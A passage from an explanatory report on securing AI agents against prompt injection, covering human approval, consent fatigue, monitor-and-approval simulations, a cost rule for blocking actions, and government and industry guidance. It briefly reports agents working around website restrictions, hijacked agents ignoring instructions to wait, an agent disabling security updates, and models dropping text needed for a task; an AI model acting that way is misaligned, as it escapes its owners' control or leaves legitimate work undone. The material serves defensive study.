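Human approval restores this usefulness safely only if software outside the model makes the agent wait for it, because a hijacked agent could ignore an instruction to wait. The person approving also needs to see the details that matter, which the confirmation boxes in Invariant Labs' demonstrations did not show.

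Each request takes time and makes the agent wait. An agent that starts a long job in the evening may stop at its first request and do nothing until morning. Anthropic told NIST that much of the efficiency benefit disappears if every action needs approval, and that the person might as well do the task directly. Anthropic also warns of "consent fatigue" when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, in which people get used to clicking through the requests and approval stops working as a check.

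Approval and access limits can partly replace each other. Anthropic notes that an agent can work more freely in a tightly restricted environment, while an agent in a more open one depends more on approval of individual actions. For example, a coding agent that can only change a disposable copy of a project hardly needs to ask before each edit.

### How people approve and delegate

The best public data on these habits comes from a study Anthropic published in February 2026, which covered millions of interactions with its models, including through Claude Code. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. According to jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI research, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with at least 750 used it over 40% of the time. Some of this rise may reflect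 people changing the default to suit themselves as they get to know the product, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work alone for long periods but stepping in when something seems unusual. They still supervised the agent but had mostly stopped checking each step in advance.

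That approach suits programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit. It is much weaker for an agent that sends email or makes payments, because an interruption comes too late once the message or money has been sent. The approach also requires someone to be watching. Claude Code's typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but its longest turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long.

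Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. A high rate is compatible with careful review, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The share of harmful requests that people refuse would be a more useful figure, but none of these accounts gives it.

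Anthropic suggests asking people fewer and better questions. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude studies the code without changing anything and then presents a plan, so the user can judge the approach before the work starts. Anthropic acknowledges that this works only if the plan is short enough to read. Foerster and colleagues list the chance to inspect a plan as one advantage of their design, but its 213-line programs for operating a computer would be too long. An ordinary agent can also depart from an approved plan after reading hostile content, whereas CaMeL's interpreter runs the program as written.

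Claude also asks for clarification on its own initiative. It did so in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. These questions could prevent mistakes such as deleting the wrong emails because a request was ambiguous. They offer less protection against an attack, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may have no reason to ask about it.

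### The workload in the policy-enforcement study

Aljumaily and colleagues also estimated how often a system with human approval would need to request it. In their simulation, each tool had a severity score, and calls at or above a certain score went to a reviewer. In some setups, the reviewer also received lower-scoring calls once the agent had read untrusted content. The table gives the number of approval requests per legitimate task and the share of disguised attacks that succeeded in a single attempt.

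| Setup | Requests per task | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 63% |
| Strictest monitor, no approval | 0 | 4% |
| Strictest monitor, with approval for severe actions | 0.31 | 4% |
| Strictest monitor, with approval also for milder actions after untrusted content | 0.57 | 1% |
| Both kinds of approval, without a monitor | 0.60 | 18% |

Requiring approval for severe actions added no security, because the monitor had already blocked every harmful call severe enough to reach the reviewer. The reviewer still had to answer a request in about a third of tasks. Approval helped with milder actions that the monitor had to allow, such as writing a report. On its own, approval was considerably weaker than the monitor, even though it required the most attention from the reviewer.

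At these rates, someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a day would get 16 to 30 requests. At half a minute each, they would take 8 to 15 minutes, not counting the interruptions. The real number could be much higher or lower. The simulated tasks had only one to three planned calls, and the researchers assumed that 40% of legitimate tasks involved untrusted content. An assistant that reads strangers' email would exceed that share on most days. But the LivePI defence required review only about once in every 15 ordinary tasks.

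No real person took part in the simulation. The researchers assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate ones, and that attention declines as routine requests increase. Leaving aside the effect of repeated requests, the share of harmful calls caught at these workloads is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.3*L*)

*L* is the average number of requests per legitimate task. At 0.57 requests, the reviewer catches about 75%. Attention plausibly declines, but the size of the decline is a guess.

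The simulation also suggests that some requests are not worth making. Raising the severity score that triggers ordinary approval to the maximum, while keeping the extra review after untrusted content, cut requests by a third, from 0.56 to 0.38 per task, without increasing the average harm from attacks. This result depends partly on the assumption about fatigue, but also on the monitor, which had made many of the requests redundant.

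### Where each approach falls short

Policies fitted to a task preserve most of an agent's usefulness when the request determines the steps, as it does in most AgentDojo tasks. When the steps depend on what the agent reads, CaMeL often can't complete the task. Progent can, but only if a person or an automated system approves the extra access. Automatic approval keeps the agent fast but removes the guarantee that its access can't grow without a person's consent. Human approval keeps that guarantee, but each unexpected need adds a request, so people would get the most requests in the varied work for which a flexible agent is most useful.

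Neither approach does much to prevent harm that requires no extra access. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that make an agent favour one of several valid products. A rule that lets an agent buy headphones also lets it buy the pair an attacker is promoting, and a person asked to approve the purchase would see an ordinary pair at a believable price.

The owner of the email assistant could combine the two approaches by letting it reply freely to known colleagues and requiring approval only when it writes to someone new. Most replies would then go out without delay, and forwarding the inbox to a stranger would need the owner's approval. But if a hostile message had supplied a false date for the budget meeting, the assistant could still send that date to Maria without approval.

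## How much access do governments and developers advise?

Anyone who decides whether an agent may take an action risks allowing one that an attacker chose or blocking one that the owner wanted. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a simple rule for choosing between these two risks.

### The break-even probability

Hermon and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon devised the rule for the narrower decision of whether a system should keep or drop a suspicious piece of text. They had found that models often resist planted instructions by ignoring text they need for the task. In 252 tests with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, so the attack success rate was zero. But in 27% to 47% of the tests, depending on the model, they behaved as if the planted text weren't there, although the task required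 them to handle it as data. The attack success rate doesn't measure this failure.

The same reasoning works for an agent's action. Let *p* be the probability that the action serves an attacker, *H* the cost of the harm if it does, and *B* the cost of blocking it if it doesn't. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

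*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

As an illustration with invented amounts, suppose the email assistant proposes to pay a new supplier. A payment to a thief would cost the owner $5,000, and blocking a genuine payment would cost $20 in wasted time. The break-even probability is 20 ÷ 5,020, or about 0.4%. The owner should block such payments if more than one in 251 is fraudulent, even though nearly all the blocked payments would then be genuine. Other amounts give very different answers:

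| Cost of harm | Cost of a wrong block | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | 16.7% |
| $5,000 | $20 | 0.4% |
| $5,000 | $500 | 9.1% |
| $500,000 | $20 | 0.004% |

Hermon and colleagues conclude that no fixed policy suits every deployment. A translation service should keep almost all suspicious text, while an agent that triggers financial transactions should block it even on weak evidence. A more capable model may estimate *p* better, but how much a loss matters still depends on the owner.

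They acknowledge that real systems have more than two options, including asking the owner. If asking costs $1 of the owner's time and the owner always answers correctly, asking is the cheapest choice in the $5,000 example when *p* is between 0.02% and 95%. This helps explain why asking for approval is so popular as a safeguard, although people who get too many requests stop reading them.

### Why defenders rarely know the numbers

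An owner can't work out *p* from published attack success rates alone, because it also depends on what share of messages are attacks. If one email in 1,000 is an attack and 3% of attacks work, about three emails in 100,000 (0.003%) lead to a hijacking. That is far below the break-even point in the $5,000 example, so blocking every action would be wasteful. The share could be much higher among payments to new recipients, because a thief needs such payments and most owners seldom make them. Few owners have the records to work this out. *p* may also rise once attackers learn that an agent allows something.

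The cost of harm, *H*, is hard to estimate because a few very large losses can dominate the average. A company that has never had a serious incident can't learn much about *H* from its own history. Wrongly blocked actions are more common, but nobody records the jobs that people stopped requesting.

The harm from giving agents too much or too little access also falls on different people. If a hijacked assistant sends phishing messages to its owner's friends, the friends may lose more than the owner. A developer loses customers when its agent refuses too much, but it may not reimburse a customer whose money is stolen. Two organisations with the same evidence can therefore recommend different amounts of access.

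### The case for low-risk tasks only

The most restrictive advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies abroad. In May 2026 they told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggested considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

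The agencies are also concerned about harm that doesn't involve an outside attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them. The agencies warn that existing security tests may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An organisation therefore can't be confident in its estimate of how often an agent will go wrong, but it can limit how much damage the agent could do. Until practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

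The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, widening their access and independence as evaluations justify it and reducing both after failures. They also say that high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, should require a person's approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact.

Taken literally, the advice would rule out most email assistants, because most inboxes contain something sensitive. But the agencies also give detailed instructions for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would rarely take, so they presumably expect some organisations to give agents more access than they recommend.

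Security agencies have an interest in caution because they have to deal with breaches of government systems and critical infrastructure, but lose nothing when a company does without an agent. In the cost model, they have reason to weight *H* heavily and *B* very little. This weighting suits a power company better than a shop that wants an agent to sort its newsletters.

### The case against too much restriction

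Anthropic told NIST in March that "the cost of error is high in both directions". It argues that agents need some independence to be worth using, so it objects to requiring approval for every action. As evidence of the benefits, it cites its own research, which reports that its staff were roughly two to three times as productive as a year earlier, and that lawyers were writing evaluation scripts and designers were shipping code. Because the research covers Anthropic's own staff using its own product, it is weak evidence of what other employers would gain.

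Anthropic also warns that overly restrictive approaches could give an advantage to companies and countries that care less about security, though it doesn't estimate this risk. It objects to detailed rules because developers are still trying very different designs, and a rule written now could lock in one that later turns out to be less useful or less secure.

Anthropic's practical advice is closer to the agencies' than these arguments suggest. It recommends sandboxes, credentials limited to the task, and separate memory for each session, with more protection for agents that have more access. For example, a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic would rather companies ask how much damage a compromised agent could do than whether anyone can compromise it.

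Anthropic also widens access gradually. It first released its browser extension to about 1,000 subscribers and added safeguards before opening it to all paying users. This is sensible, but it didn't catch the fake-click flaw that Manifold Security reported in the same extension in May.

The main disagreement is over sensitive work, which the agencies would keep agents away from for now and Anthropic would allow with stronger protection. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers use them for more valuable work. It says market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies demand guarantees before they adopt agents. Later in the same letter, it says that makers of tools for agents are rewarded for "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both can be true. A bank can insist on a security review, but someone connecting a calendar at home can't, so the market argument is weakest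 for people who have little power to protect themselves.

### Replies to the US government

Anthropic's letter answered an inquiry from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In its January announcement, NIST asked, among other things, about ways to constrain and monitor agents' access, and said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

In May, CAISI staff summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They also agreed that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. This complicates the argument that restrictions hold agents back, because some customers may use an agent they would otherwise avoid if they trust the limits on it.

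*Securing AI Agent Systems*, by the think tank Technology Policy Institute, summarizes more than 80 replies. Many respondents recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring. Several, including the search company Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules enforced outside the model. Others wanted more human oversight when the stakes are higher. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent renewing a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one.

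Respondents differed more over how detailed and binding the advice should be. Trade associations wanted it to be voluntary and flexible. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that blanket rules could undermine useful agents without making them meaningfully safer. The App Association asked NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a giant company, because advice based on that assumption could shut out small developers.

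BSA, a software industry group, said that fixed policies are difficult to enforce on agents that switch between tools, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The AgentDyn results support this, since most tasks failed with a fixed tool list. This is a good reason to let limits change during a task, but a weaker reason to leave them out of official guidance.

*Agent Security RFI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, predicts that without mature frameworks for trusting agents' judgement, adoption will either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach. On this view, better measurement would help both people who want agents to have more access and those who want them to have less. Anthropic likewise wants the government to concentrate on common tests and definitions, so that buyers can compare products.

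Many recommendations matched what the respondent sells. Okta, which sells login and identity management, wanted agents to have their own digital identities. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. These may still be good ideas, but the number of companies that recommend a control is poor evidence of how well it works.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten practices, also voluntary, for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. The practices cover significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and in breach of its operator's limits, which partly fills the gap Anthropic had complained about in March. They do not cover actions directed by an attacker, as in an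 ordinary hijacking. The NSA and CISA were also the two American agencies behind the May guidance.

### Who chooses, and who is responsible

OpenAI leaves much of the choice to its customers, and its strictest setting, Lockdown Mode, is optional. It says some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully addressed, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept them. To help them decide, it puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features. In Codex, for instance, the label appears beside the setting that gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of what the setting changes and when access is appropriate. OpenAI will remove a label once it judges protection has improved enough.

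This fits Hermon and colleagues' conclusion that the strength of a defence should be adjustable, because its drawbacks differ between deployments. But users usually know less than OpenAI about how likely an attack is, and a label doesn't show them. Their choice can also expose other people, such as colleagues whose messages are in a connected inbox. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make Lockdown Mode optional, since it removes many of the features that make ChatGPT attractive as an agent.

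Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among everyone involved. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its June brief, the duties are roughly as follows:

- **Developers** anticipate how others will use their models, assess the risks and keep improving resistance to prompt injection and memory poisoning.
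- **Deployers**, who offer agents to users, apply sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring, and keep logs where appropriate.
- **Users** choose the agent's tasks and permissions. Others should help them understand the risks and withdraw permissions when they wish.

Shops and websites that agents visit may also be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do. The brief lists toolmakers as a separate group but describes them only as suppliers of parts that others build into agents. This gap is notable because attacks on tools and tool calls were the largest class in Truong-Le and colleagues' review.

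It makes sense for each party to secure what it controls, but users often control less than the division implies. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot users had to rely on Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. The forum assigns practical duties but doesn't settle who should pay when one party's failure harms another, a question that matters a great deal to its members.

The forum accepts that limiting an agent's scope may make it less usable. It is interested in granting permissions for a single task and revoking them afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. It also repeats parts of Anthropic's letter almost word for word, so the two should not count as independent opinions.

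### Stopping at a limit

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct on September 14, 2026, that covers only its in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If a limit prevents a model from finishing a task, the model must fail the task rather than work around the rules.

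Under such a code, an assistant without email access should tell its owner that it can't send the message, instead of putting it in a calendar invitation. The same rule would have forbidden much of what Claude did on real websites when it worked around restrictions. Agents following the rule would leave more work unfinished, but the limits on them would hold more reliably.

The code governs how a model behaves, not what it can access, so it can't replace limits enforced by other software. There is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the code is meant to guide models from 2027.

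The priority is older than the draft code. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems built for particular problems over unlimited, highly autonomous ones. In November 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company would put human control first at the expense of maximum capability. A reputation for control could help Microsoft sell AI to cautious companies. Microsoft gives up little by making the promise while the code is a draft, but it will give up more if customers find that a rival's model finishes tasks that Microsoft's model abandons.
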